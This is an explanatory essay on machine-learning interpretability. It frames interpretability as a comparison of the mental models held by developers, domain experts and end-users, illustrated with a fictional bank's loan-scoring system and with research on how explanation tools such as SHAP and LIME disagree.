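# Interpretability as a comparison of mental models between developers, domain experts and end-users

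## Who holds which mental model when a machine-learning system is built?

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand what a trained system does and why. Interest in it grew as banks, hospitals and other organisations came to rely on systems that nobody can understand by reading them. Most of the research proposes techniques for computing an explanation from a system. But the people who receive the explanation have their own beliefs about the subject and the machine, and psychologists call a working set of such beliefs a mental model. The person who builds a lending system, the specialist who checks it and the clerk who uses it may have three quite different mental models. According to one account of how organisations approach interpretability, much of the work consists of comparing these models.

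### ML models, predictions and explanations

A machine-learning (ML) model is a rule for turning inputs, which practitioners call features, into a prediction. A training program derives the rule from past cases, so no programmer writes it out.

A fictional bank lends to small businesses. Its data scientist gathers the records of old loans. Each record lists features of the borrower, such as monthly income, savings, years of trading and the sum requested, and what happened to the loan. She has to decide what counts as a default, and chooses three missed payments in the first two years. The training program adjusts the ML model until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The ML model then estimates each new applicant's probability of default, and the bank declines everyone who scores above 15 per cent. This cut-off is outside the ML model but inside the system. Martens, Shmueli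 and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, count business rules and decision logic of this kind as part of an AI system.

A self-employed caterer applies for $20,000. Her score is 22 per cent, the bank turns her down, and somebody now has to say why.

A person can see directly how some ML models reach a result. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). Anyone can look up which terms raised the caterer's total. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and a reader can trace the caterer's path through it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) observes that decision-makers can defend a logistic regression to executives, shareholders and regulators, but not a system based on a deep neural network. Practitioners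 call such opaque models black boxes. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of model, because a formula with hundreds of variables or a tree with thousands of branches is also too complex for a person to follow, as *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) points out.

For a black box, developers usually use a second program to explain the model from the outside. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME does this by making many slightly altered copies of the caterer's application, collecting the ML model's score for each, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they hold only for applicants much like her. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between her score and the average score among the features. The rule gives each feature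 its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. If the average score is 8 per cent, SHAP might split her extra 14 points into 11 for uneven monthly income, 6 for a short trading record and minus 3 for her savings. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. For example, she would have passed if she had asked for $12,000 or less. An explanation by example shows earlier borrowers with similar records and how their loans turned out.

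These methods address different questions, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. The SHAP result above omits the requested sum because $20,000 is a typical request at this bank and did not set the caterer apart from the average, but lowering it would still have got her the loan. Results can also differ because a method is unstable. Martens and colleagues describe an approximate SHAP calculation that picks out two different sets of important features when run twice with different random seeds.

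### What a mental model is

According to Hong and colleagues, researchers usually hold that interpretability arises when a person's mental model of how a system will behave matches what it does. The term "mental model" comes from psychology, where it has a longer history and more than one meaning.

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide action. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that predicts tides correctly although its structure does not resemble the earth and moon. In Craik's view, a mental model must match its object's inputs and outputs but need not resemble its structure.

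The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on mental models. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) argues that people reason by imagining the possibilities that fit what they know and drawing a conclusion from them. Each mental model represents one set of possibilities, mirrors the structure of the situation as far as possible, and includes what is true but leaves out what is false. Working memory limits how many models a person can hold in mind, and people have difficulty with more than three. In one study, members of the public drew conclusions from pairs of either-or statements. Just over 20 per cent of the conclusions were right when the statements left two possibilities open, and fewer than 5 per cent when they left five. The most common answers fitted only one of the possibilities.

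Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that two books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983. Johnson-Laird's was general, while the collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens covered people's beliefs about particular things such as heat, electricity and falling objects. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, still contrasts Johnson-Laird's temporary representations in working memory with the lasting knowledge that people bring to a familiar domain, and defines a mental model as a representation that supports "understanding, reasoning, and prediction". Research on interpretability mostly needs the sense of lasting knowledge. For example, a credit officer's understanding of why small firms fail takes years to form and outlasts any single loan application.

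Mental models can help explain how people heat their homes. As Gentner describes, the anthropologist Willett Kempton inferred two mental models of the thermostat from interviews. Some people thought it was a valve, like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. Others thought, correctly for most household systems, that it was a switch with a target temperature. Kempton then looked at thermostat records from real homes and found behavior that matched both models. Some families set the dial twice a day, as the switch model implies. Others constantly turned it up and down, as the valve model implies, and used a lot of fuel as a result.

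Most later work on technology relies on a distinction from the collection's first chapter, Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*. The chapter distinguishes the target system from the conceptual model that designers, teachers or engineers devise of it, and from the mental model that a user forms by interacting with it. The conceptual model should be accurate, consistent and complete, while the user's mental model is usually inaccurate and only has to work. Norman adds a fourth item, the researcher's conception of the user's mental model, which is a guess that only observation and experiment can check.

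His scheme fits a calculator better than a black box, because the designer of a calculator can write down everything it does. The bank's data scientist knows her data and her training program in detail, but she too relies on a mental model to predict how the ML model will score an unusual applicant. Her mental model is better informed than other people's but still incomplete. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes an extreme case, in which even the creators of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, cannot fully anticipate what a system can do before they watch it respond.

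Norman also pointed out, as the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* explains, that a designer does not talk with the user directly. The designer's ideas reach the user through the product, which the user may interpret differently. At the bank, the product is a screen with a score, a decision and perhaps one line of explanation.

### Knowing the problem and knowing the system

The phrase "mental model" causes confusion when a writer doesn't say whose model it is and what it is about. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the National Academies Press, identifies this problem in research on ordinary software and divides what a person can know into the task, the interface used to carry it out, and the underlying architecture. The report also distinguishes what users know, which researchers try to describe, from what they should know, which designers try to specify.

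Someone who distrusts a word processor doubts only the software, but someone who distrusts a loan score may doubt the software or hold a different view of the borrower. Machine learning therefore requires a distinction between two mental models. A mental model of the problem is what a person believes about the subject itself, for instance what makes borrowers default. A mental model of the system is what the person believes about how the ML model reaches its predictions and when it fails. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions a rejected applicant might ask: why did the system deny me credit, and why am I not creditworthy? An ML model can predict well from features that only correlate with the real causes, so a true answer to the first question may not answer the second. According to them, even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping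 the two apart.

Liao and Vaughan distinguish a functional mental model, which covers what a system is for and how to use it, from a structural one, which covers how and why it works. According to UC Irvine's course page *Mental models*, functional knowledge is good for everyday use, but dealing with breakdowns requires structural knowledge, which people find hard to pick up from use alone. In a 1984 study that Gentner cites, people who had learned how a simulated device worked operated it more accurately and diagnosed its faults better than people who had learned only the procedure. Gentner uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to illustrate the harm a wrong mental model can do. The operators saw high pressure in the coolant, concluded that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts off. There was actually dangerously little coolant, and it was turning to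 steam, which raised the pressure.

### Where mental models fall short

Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. All were reasonably experienced, and all pressed the clear button before every new problem, often several times, whether or not the machine needed it. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she feared wiping the memory by accident. From these and similar observations, Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people have a limited ability to "run" them, and that people forget the details of devices they have not used for a while and confuse similar devices. People also keep habits that they themselves call superstitions, and press extra buttons to save themselves some thinking. The extra presses make sense because one rule that works on every calculator is easier to remember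 than a separate rule for each.

Norman offered these as observations, some of them informal. Liao and Vaughan reasonably treat several of them as likely obstacles to explaining AI systems, but this is not yet a finding about AI. There is better evidence for another weakness, that mental models are slow to change. A fair proportion of college students say that a ball whirled on a string keeps curving after the string is released, and Gentner reports that even students who have studied physics for a few years make this error. A person can also hold two incompatible mental models in the same domain without noticing, because nothing prompts them to compare the two. For example, they may explain a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle evaporating another.

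### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners in industry, sort the people around an ML model into three roles. Builders design, train and test the model and connect it to the organisation's data; most are data scientists or data engineers. Breakers know enough about the subject or the requirements to judge whether the model behaves sensibly, but need not know much about machine learning. They include domain experts such as physicians or business analysts, product managers who check the model against business goals, and auditors who check it against the law. Consumers use the model's output, such as a doctor with a mortality prediction, an engineer who wants to know which pump will fail, or a bank representative who has to explain a refusal. Consumers often work for the same company as the builders. The main figures in the three roles are the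 developer, the domain expert and the end-user, respectively.

One person can have more than one role. One of the interviewees was a medical doctor whose main role the study lists as data scientist, and the study describes physicians both as experts who help to develop a system and as users of the result. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* raises the possibility that a person who designs a system and later uses it ends up with two separate understandings of it. The scheme of builders, breakers and consumers also leaves out the caterer. Liao and Vaughan put people in her position in a separate category, impacted groups.

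At the fictional bank the three roles fall to three employees, and each has a view of the caterer's application before seeing the score.

The data scientist expects a refusal because the caterer's income varies widely from month to month, and borrowers with such incomes defaulted more often in the old loans. She also knows that the training data contained few caterers, so she would rely on this score less than on a shopkeeper's.

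The credit analyst, who checks the ML model as a domain expert, expects an approval. He knows from years of dealing with caterers that their income comes from summer weddings and Christmas parties, so he looks at the healthy yearly total and puts the risk slightly above average. He assumes that the ML model also adjusts for the season, as any competent lender would, but it doesn't because it has no feature for the applicant's trade or the time of year.

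The branch representative also expects an approval, but for a different reason. He has known the caterer for a long time, she has never missed a payment, and he believes that people who have always paid will keep paying. He pictures the system as a checklist on which a clean record is enough for approval. He is good at using the system and has noticed that requesting a smaller loan sometimes turns a refusal into an approval, but he cannot explain why.

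Suppose the screen now shows "uneven monthly income" as the main reason for the refusal. The data scientist expected this. The analyst sees a fault in the ML model. The representative learns that the system takes swings in monthly income into account, but still can't tell the caterer what she could do differently.

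## Why call interpretability a comparison of mental models?

The words "uneven monthly income" on the bank's screen left each of the three employees in a different position. A researcher testing whether the ML model is interpretable would normally study only one of them, for example by showing the branch representative more applications and checking whether he can now predict the decisions.

### One person and one ML model

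That test follows from the usual view, in which interpretability is the fit between one person's mental model of a system and what the system does. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes mental models as helping users understand how an AI system operates, and links better mental models to better performance when people work with AI. Interpretability in this sense is also easy to measure. Hong and colleagues, whose interviews are the main source for a different view, mention researchers who measured it by how long people take to predict an ML model's output.

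Definitions in this tradition rarely state who has to understand the system. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, tried to repair this. They write about health care and suggest treating an AI system as a member of the clinical team. Colleagues in an operating theatre have to find out what the others believe about the task, and a team likewise needs some expression of how the AI system reaches its predictions. Their definitions build on one another, and the word "model" in them covers mental models as well as ML models:

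- A *model* is a "simplified representation of a thing" that makes it easier to understand, predict and possibly control that thing.
- An *explanation* is "an expression or reformulation of the model in a different medium", one that people can share.
- An *accurate expression* is one that "would allow an accurate reproduction of the results of the model", given some extra computation or logical work.
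- The *context* consists of the purpose (the goal behind the model and the explanation), the audience (the people who are to use the model and receive the explanation) and the language (the form of expression, which may be words, a chart or a formula).
- A *good explanation* expresses the model accurately, uses language that the audience can understand, and helps to achieve the purpose.
- A model counts as *explainable* if it is possible to create a good explanation of it.

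So no model is explainable to everybody. A regression formula may satisfy a statistician but mean nothing to a patient who wants to know why his heart is at risk.

To check whether a model is explainable, an evaluator has to name the purpose, audience and language, then test accuracy, understanding and usefulness. Merry and colleagues use the example of charts in New Zealand's primary care handbook that summarise a statistical model of heart-disease risk. A doctor looks up the patient's age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol and reads off a coloured band, such as a risk of 2.5 to 5 per cent. The charts are accurate to the width of the band. An evaluator could test the language by studying whether doctors and patients take up the charts and understand them, and test the purpose by running a trial to see whether patients end up healthier.

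The right test for interpretability depends on its purpose. LYNA, a neural network, highlights regions of microscope images where cancer may have spread. If pathologists only need to find the cancer, a randomised trial of their work with LYNA is enough. If they also want to learn why a region looks cancerous, the test is whether the explanation leads to new hypotheses about how such cancers form. Merry and colleagues proposed these tests but did not run them.

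At the bank, "uneven monthly income" is a bad explanation by this standard. The representative understands the words, but he cannot use them to work out anybody's score or to advise the caterer. It would help him much more to know that a request for $12,000 would have passed. This explanation still fails a strict reading of the accuracy test, because he cannot reproduce the other decisions from one reversed decision. Merry and colleagues accept that an explanation may be less precise than the model, and say that how much this matters depends on the context.

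Naming the audience improves on the usual view. But the definition still considers only what passes from the model to the people who receive the explanation. Their existing beliefs about the subject count only where these affect their understanding or the purpose. The credit analyst could fully understand a good explanation of the ML model and still believe that the model misjudges caterers.

Merry and colleagues' account of teams contains much of what is missing. They say that each pair in a team of three can share some beliefs even if no belief is common to all three. They also discuss a study, which did not involve AI, where operating-theatre staff sorted cards to show the order of tasks and who was responsible for each. The sorted cards express the staff's mental models, and the proposed test is whether the cards expose dangerous misunderstandings between people.

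### What 22 practitioners described

Hong and colleagues found little research on how interpretability works inside organisations, so they interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare, manufacturing and social media. They started with acquaintances in industry who built or used advanced ML models, and asked them to suggest others. They recorded the interviews, which averaged 52 minutes, and used slides to guide each conversation through the interviewee's background, projects, experience with interpretability and difficulties.

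The researchers then coded the transcripts, attaching short labels to passages so that they could group those on the same topic. Two of them separately coded some of the interviews, compared their labels and agreed on a structure of roles, processes, goals and strategies. They coded the rest with this structure in mind, and the third researcher went through the material independently. The findings are the three researchers' joint interpretation and include few counts.

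According to the interviewees, interpretability work starts before an ML model exists. A principal data scientist in finance asks the client what they think drives the outcome, then goes through the available variables to see which make sense. In heavily regulated industries, some developers and auditors write a "model white paper" that explains each feature and why using it is legal.

During building and validation, developers look at single cases, at features and at rival ML models. Domain experts help them choose test cases for which everyone knows how the ML model should behave. The head of a consulting firm said that the most important features are usually banal, and that the fifth or sixth is where he starts to find something new that the business could influence. Developers also have to tell other people how far to trust the ML model. Several found it hard to work out what those people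 did not know, which some called the "curse of knowledge".

After deployment, a strange prediction may come from the data pipeline around the ML model, so people have to understand the whole system. End-users also ask for reasons most often at this stage. The head of AI at a bank that scores business loans said that representatives need explanations to justify refusals to customers. Because they want to grant more loans, they also look for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval.

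Hong and colleagues sort the goals of this work into three groups: checking and improving the ML model, making decisions or learning about the subject, and gaining confidence themselves and winning the trust of others. An interviewee in manufacturing gave an example of learning. Stopping an oil pump costs money, and the manager will ask why it happened. An ML model that shows which factor caused the failure helps the engineer answer, and may help prevent another. To build trust, the data scientist in finance spent a long time giving internal auditors plots and tools they could use to explain his work to their superiors. In return, he gained more freedom in choosing types of ML model.

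Hong and colleagues draw four themes from this material: interpretability is cooperative, is a process, is a comparison of mental models, and depends on context. More than half of the interviewees described discussions with other groups, and an engineer at a transport company called interpretability "communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". The work also has no clear end, and a medical doctor who works as a data scientist described feedback meetings about every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again". What counts as interpretable depends on who is using the model. One data scientist in healthcare found that a list of the top ten features did not help doctors, who had five things they always looked at.

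Cooperation has a drawback too. A design manager at a software company worried that people come to trust an AI system because everyone around them is rushing ahead with it, and then build on it, adding layers of assumptions that nobody has checked.

### How developers make the comparison

Hong and colleagues argue that the developer's understanding of the problem influences how mental models are compared. The claim that interpretability is such a comparison therefore goes beyond the observation that people talk to each other at work.

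The comparison begins with trying to learn what other people think. The design manager said his team tries to bring people closer to the end-user. They want to ask the people the system will affect what they need "in order to have confidence", rather than decide for themselves what would be "awesome". Several other interviewees described teams that work hard to understand end-users' mental models.

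The developer then has to relate what they learn to the ML model, using their own intuitions about how it behaves. For example, the head of machine learning at an internet company used her expertise to recognise that she could express many end-users' expectations as shape constraints, such as the rule that a higher grade average never lowers a score. Her team could then guarantee that the ML model met these expectations.

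A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the person or the ML model is wrong. According to Hong and colleagues, developers decided which to blame based on what they themselves believed was the right answer. The doctor who works as a data scientist said that in his organisation a person always does a reading before the computer gives a recommendation, so that the recommendation cannot bias the reading. Ideally, he wants to understand when the ML model was right and then persuade the person to follow it, which requires somebody who can tell when it was right.

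Other interviewees had general expectations about who makes mistakes and how large those mistakes are. The chief technology officer of a software company thought that people who forecast for a living are often wrong but seldom wildly wrong, because they understand the subject, whereas a system that has only learned from data can be off by orders of magnitude. The head of the consulting firm looks for what he calls the client's "superstition", a firmly held false belief. He expects most of a client's beliefs to be true and some to be folk wisdom, so he needs his own standard to tell them apart.

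In the loan example, suppose the analyst tells the data scientist that the ML model is wrong about the caterer. If the data scientist believes that irregular income is a sign of risk in any trade, she will explain the score to him again, perhaps with a better chart. If she suspects that the old loans included too few caterers to judge by, she will look for data on applicants' trades. Whether she tries to persuade him or change the ML model depends on her own beliefs about borrowers.

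Two interviewees said that people are not easy to interpret either. The head of machine learning said that her team at least knows which inputs an ML model acts on, whereas nobody knows whether a human decision-maker took someone's skin color into account, possibly not even the decision-maker. The design manager expected a "terrible response" from anyone asked why they interpreted something as they did. If the interviewees are right, a developer who wants to compare mental models cannot simply ask people to describe them.

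### Six pairs at the bank

Three people and one ML model make six pairs, and in the caterer's case each pair turns up something different.

| Pair | What the comparison turns up | Does the usual view cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| End-user and ML model | The representative thinks a clean payment record is enough. The ML model's score also depends on swings in monthly income. | Yes, this is the standard case |
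| Domain expert and ML model | The analyst assumes an adjustment for the season. The ML model has no feature for trade or time of year. | Yes, if the analyst is the one person under study |
| Developer and ML model | The data scientist expects a refusal and gets one, but would rely on this score less than on a shopkeeper's. | Yes, if she is the one person under study |
| Developer and domain expert | She takes uneven income as a sign of risk. He takes it as normal for catering. | No |
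| Developer and end-user | She knows that the ML model produces a probability from many features. He pictures a checklist. | No |
| Domain expert and end-user | Both expect an approval, the analyst because of the yearly total and the representative because of the payment record. | No |

The usual view covers only pairs of the ML model and one person, and considers only that person's mental model of the system. Once the analyst learns that the ML model has no feature for the applicant's trade, his mental model of the system becomes more accurate, so by the usual standard the ML model has become more interpretable to him. But he still disagrees with it about caterers, and he now has a better reason to distrust it.

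The analyst and the representative have the opposite problem, because their agreement hides a difference between their mental models. Both see a refusal they did not expect, so nothing on the screen would reveal the difference. It would show if the applicant were a caterer with a healthy yearly total and no payment history. The analyst would probably approve her, but the representative would have no basis for a decision.

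Designers had compared different people's mental models before the interviews. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) summarises a design process by Eiband and colleagues. A team describes the system as experts understand it, finds out how users see it, records where the two differ, and uses the result to decide what the system needs to explain. This process covers the developer and the end-user, but it compares only their views of the system, so it would not cover the dispute over whether a caterer's uneven income is a bad sign.

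A list of pairs also makes the roles look more separate than they are. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that Hoffman and colleagues interviewed various stakeholders and found that the groups are not always clearly distinct. For example, an analyst who also meets customers would have two roles in the list.

### What the interviews can support

Most of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed were developers. The text of their paper lists 17 of the 22 as data scientists or ML engineers, although the participant table marks only 16. The others were software engineers, product managers and one user-experience researcher. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hear from every role and that their results reflect the views of people with a technical background. They recommend checking the results by observing people at work.

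Recruitment may also have shaped the findings. The invitation went to people who had experience with interpretability or needed to communicate the results of their ML models to others, and the interview guide included a question about who else was involved. People chosen this way are likely to describe interpretability as communication. The study is good evidence that such work exists and takes these forms, but it cannot show how common the work is among developers in general.

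The evidence for mental model comparison is also weaker than the evidence for cooperation. Hong and colleagues give no count for it, and they describe the assumption about the correct answer as "implicit" in what people told them. They relied on developers' descriptions of the comparison, including what domain experts and end-users believe, and did not observe one themselves. In Norman's terms, a second-hand account of a user's mental model is a guess until someone checks it against the user.

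### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) studied both developers and clinicians. For 18 months they followed a Norwegian team whose ML model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They interviewed the developers eight times, sat in on ten of their meetings, and spent 73 hours observing clinicians at the hospital.

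With the second infant in the trial, the clinicians were slightly worried, but the ML model estimated the risk at 1 per cent. One specialist asked to see what the ML model had seen in the video, because she was interested to know "if we are thinking alike". Here an end-user started the kind of comparison that the interview study describes. The developers were surprised that clinicians did not ask for technical explanations. Several developers had wanted to know, for their own peace of mind, which patterns the ML model had found, and a data scientist admitted that the team had assumed, without asking, that the clinicians would want this too. This supports the idea that developers start from their own understanding, although here they projected their own need for an explanation more than a view of cerebral palsy.

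The fieldwork showed something the interviews missed, which is that clinicians can settle a disagreement without putting into words what they saw. When three clinicians disagreed about an infant, one of them replayed a ten-second clip and pointed until the other two nodded. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk moments and judge for themselves. The graph lets clinicians compare their view of the infant with the output, but it shows them almost nothing about how the ML model works. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may come to feel that the model reasons as they do. A successful comparison about the problem can therefore leave a person with a wrong mental model of the system. The evidence is from one hospital, with three clinicians and nine infants, and two of the paper's authors were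 also informants, though they did not collect or analyse the data.

Interviews about systems that process text support the same conclusion. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in industry and five academics between December 2023 and September 2024. Some said that explanations that were meaningful to them could be unclear to clients or project partners. Developers could also have difficulty, as did an engineer who tried to interpret explanations of predictions about medical texts without knowing any medicine. Eleven of the 15 found their explanation methods insufficient for their goals, and the interviewees described the usual methods as infeasible for large language models. A team that builds on a language model may therefore have no list of features for a developer and a domain expert to argue over.

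van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, most of whom build products on language models that other companies trained. The questions were about evaluation, not interpretability, so the study is only indirect evidence. Still, much of what the practitioners described was comparison between people. Fifteen worked with domain experts, whom teams consulted again and again to see whether the product was getting better or worse. Thirteen described workshops and similar sessions to reach a shared understanding of how to evaluate it. When something went wrong, teams often could not tell whether the cause was the written instructions to the language model, the documents that the system had looked up, or the language model itself.

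These developers know less about their ML model than the bank's data scientist knows about hers, and their comparisons seem to be more about what a good answer would be. Here too, the developer's idea of the correct answer can differ from everyone else's. A researcher working on a voice interface for cars described sessions where people think aloud while trying the system. The language model does something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff call it a bug, but the user is delighted and says it did just what they wanted.

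## How does a developer's view of the problem decide which interpretability methods are used?

Before the analyst and the representative read "uneven monthly income" on the screen, the data scientist had chosen what the ML model predicts, which features it uses and which tool explains it. She had also looked at the tool's output and found it sensible. These decisions settled much of what the screen could show. Hong and colleagues' interviews suggest that a developer's framing of the problem guides such choices. Her framing is her view of what to predict, what counts as a right answer and what needs explaining.

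### Choosing what to predict

The bank wants to lend to firms that will repay, but its old records have no column for "good borrower". The data scientist defined a bad borrower as one who missed three payments in the first two years. Suppose an earlier borrower, also a caterer, missed her January, February and March payments, then paid everything back with interest after the wedding season. The records list her as a default, but the analyst would call her a good customer.

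The ML model learns to predict missed payments, and LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all start from its prediction. They can help people see why the model expects missed payments, but not whether missed payments were the right thing to predict. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the test records normally carry the same kind of labels as the training records, so the usual accuracy check would not reveal a fault in the labels either.

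One of the two worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company and conducted more than 50 interviews there. Their paper follows a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit or short credit histories who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

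Staff at CarCorp disagreed about whether to judge a lead by the person's salary or by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they set out to predict which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said the task was impossible without this information. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. The business analysts then offered a rule of thumb that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chances, and the team tried to predict who was above 500. Too many people were in the range around 500, the ML model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

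Each version of the task would have called for a different explanation. If the ML model had matched people to dealers, an explanation would have covered what made a borrower acceptable to a particular dealer. In the last version, it would have covered what puts someone's score above 500. This is an inference, because CarCorp never got as far as explaining anything. Passi and Barocas, who are interested in fairness, point out that people below 500 might never have reached a dealer under the last version, even if some dealers had financed such people before. They do not conclude that the first version was better, since it would have reproduced whatever biases the dealers already had.

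The team did not openly debate these consequences. By the end, one business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another, and no longer mentioned the question of what makes a good lead.

Business analysts helped CarCorp's developers frame the problem. The data scientists ruled out one target for lack of data, and the analysts supplied the threshold for the next. This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the reformulation was easy to see in it, though they report similar dynamics in other projects at the company. A developer's apparent view of the problem may partly reflect which data the organisation happened to have.

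### Choosing the features

Feature attribution can only score features that the ML model has. The bank's model has no feature for the applicant's trade, so the analyst can't learn from LIME or SHAP that the model ignores catering. If trade matters, its effect appears in the score of another feature, such as uneven monthly income.

Features can be missing for ordinary reasons. At CarCorp, a data scientist tried free tax and housing data for each postcode, but it did not help. The team considered buying credit data from the agency Experian, but he could not tell whether the data would be useful without having it, and the team decided not to buy it. The business analyst thought no dataset would capture the important causes anyway, because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as gambling or divorce.

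How a developer prepares the features also affects the explanation. When two features carry the same information, a tool can divide the importance between them, so each looks less important than it is. In the caterer's SHAP result, uneven income had 11 points and the short trading record had 6. If the data scientist had included two measures of uneven income, SHAP might have given each 5.5 points. The ML model's score would have been the same, but the short trading record would have ranked first. A screen with room for one reason would have shown that instead, and the analyst would have had nothing to object to.

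### Choosing between tools that disagree

Developers often run several explanation tools on one prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used such tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. They mostly used "disagree" to mean that the tools picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost none compared the numbers the tools gave each feature, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

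A small example shows how two correct results can differ. Suppose the bank's ML model uses only two features, the sum requested and the income ratio (the applicant's income in her best month divided by her income in her worst). Everyone with a ratio of 2 or less scores 6 per cent, while everyone with a higher ratio scores 4 per cent plus 0.9 percentage points for each $1,000 requested. One borrower in eight has a ratio above 2, and the average request is $20,000 in both groups.

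The caterer has an income ratio of 5 and asks for $20,000, so she scores 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 per cent. The average score is 7/8 × 6 + 1/8 × 22 = 8 per cent. Her score is 14 points higher, and SHAP divides those points between the two features. Knowing her income ratio raises the expected score from 8 to 22 per cent. Knowing that she wants $20,000 doesn't change it, because that is the average request. The order of the two steps makes no difference here, so the ratio gets all 14 points.

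Some of LIME's altered copies of her application have a ratio of 4.5 or 5.5, which is still far above 2, so the score stays at 22. In others, the requested amount is $19,000 or $21,000, and each change moves the score by 0.9 points.

| Tool | Income ratio | Sum requested |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 14 points | 0 points |
| LIME | 0 | 0.9 points per $1,000 |

The two tools pick different features, and neither is wrong, because SHAP compares the caterer with the average borrower, while LIME measures what would change her current score. LIME's result also depends on the setting that controls how much the copies vary. If they vary enough that some have steady incomes, LIME gives the ratio a weight too.

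A developer who thinks of her job as telling risky borrowers from safe ones will probably find the SHAP result more natural. The representative needs the other result, which implies that if the caterer asks for $8,000 less, her score will fall by 7.2 points to 14.8 per cent, just under the bank's limit of 15. If the data scientist puts only the SHAP result on his screen, he will not see the second result or be able to tell from the screen that it existed.

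To find out how common such differences are, Krishna and colleagues compared six tools: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, meaning how fast the output changes with each input. They measured agreement in several ways. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

This measure is zero in the loan example, where *k* = 1. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both.

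The tools disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants described by 20 features than on one of criminal defendants described by seven. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of tools gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. However, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of photographs almost identically. Counting the features that two tools' top lists share can overstate their agreement. For the defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists share at least three.

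They then showed each of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, five pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. When explanations disagreed, people chose the version of SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and one of the gradient tools only 7 per cent. A third of their reasons were about the tool's reputation, such as the theory behind it or how recent it was, often without any mention of the explanation itself. Another 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for data in tables. The other common reason, at 32 per cent, was that one explanation fitted the person's intuition better, for example because the number of earlier crimes ought to matter.

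Nineteen people also answered questions about their daily work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements in it. Seven of the 14 had a personal rule for choosing a tool, based on criteria such as ease of use or good documentation, and five had no way of choosing. Only two proposed measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the ML model. The paper's summary states that 86 per cent relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but that is 12 of 14 people, a small sample from which to generalise about the profession.

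### Judging whether the output looks right

Once a tool has produced a chart, the developer has to decide whether the chart makes sense. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well data scientists do this. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a task based on American census records. The ML model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one problem, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless developer might do to fill in missing values, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at exactly 38.

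Eleven data scientists at a large technology company worked through the data. Five had SHAP charts of a black-box model, and the other six had a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that a person can look at every curve. Although Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a fault, the participants found only 2.5 of the six faults on average, and four of the 11 noticed the odd ages. One saw the jump at age 38, did not know the reason for it, and decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. On average, the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

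A tool's reputation also mattered. One participant admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but assumed that a popular tool must show them for a reason.

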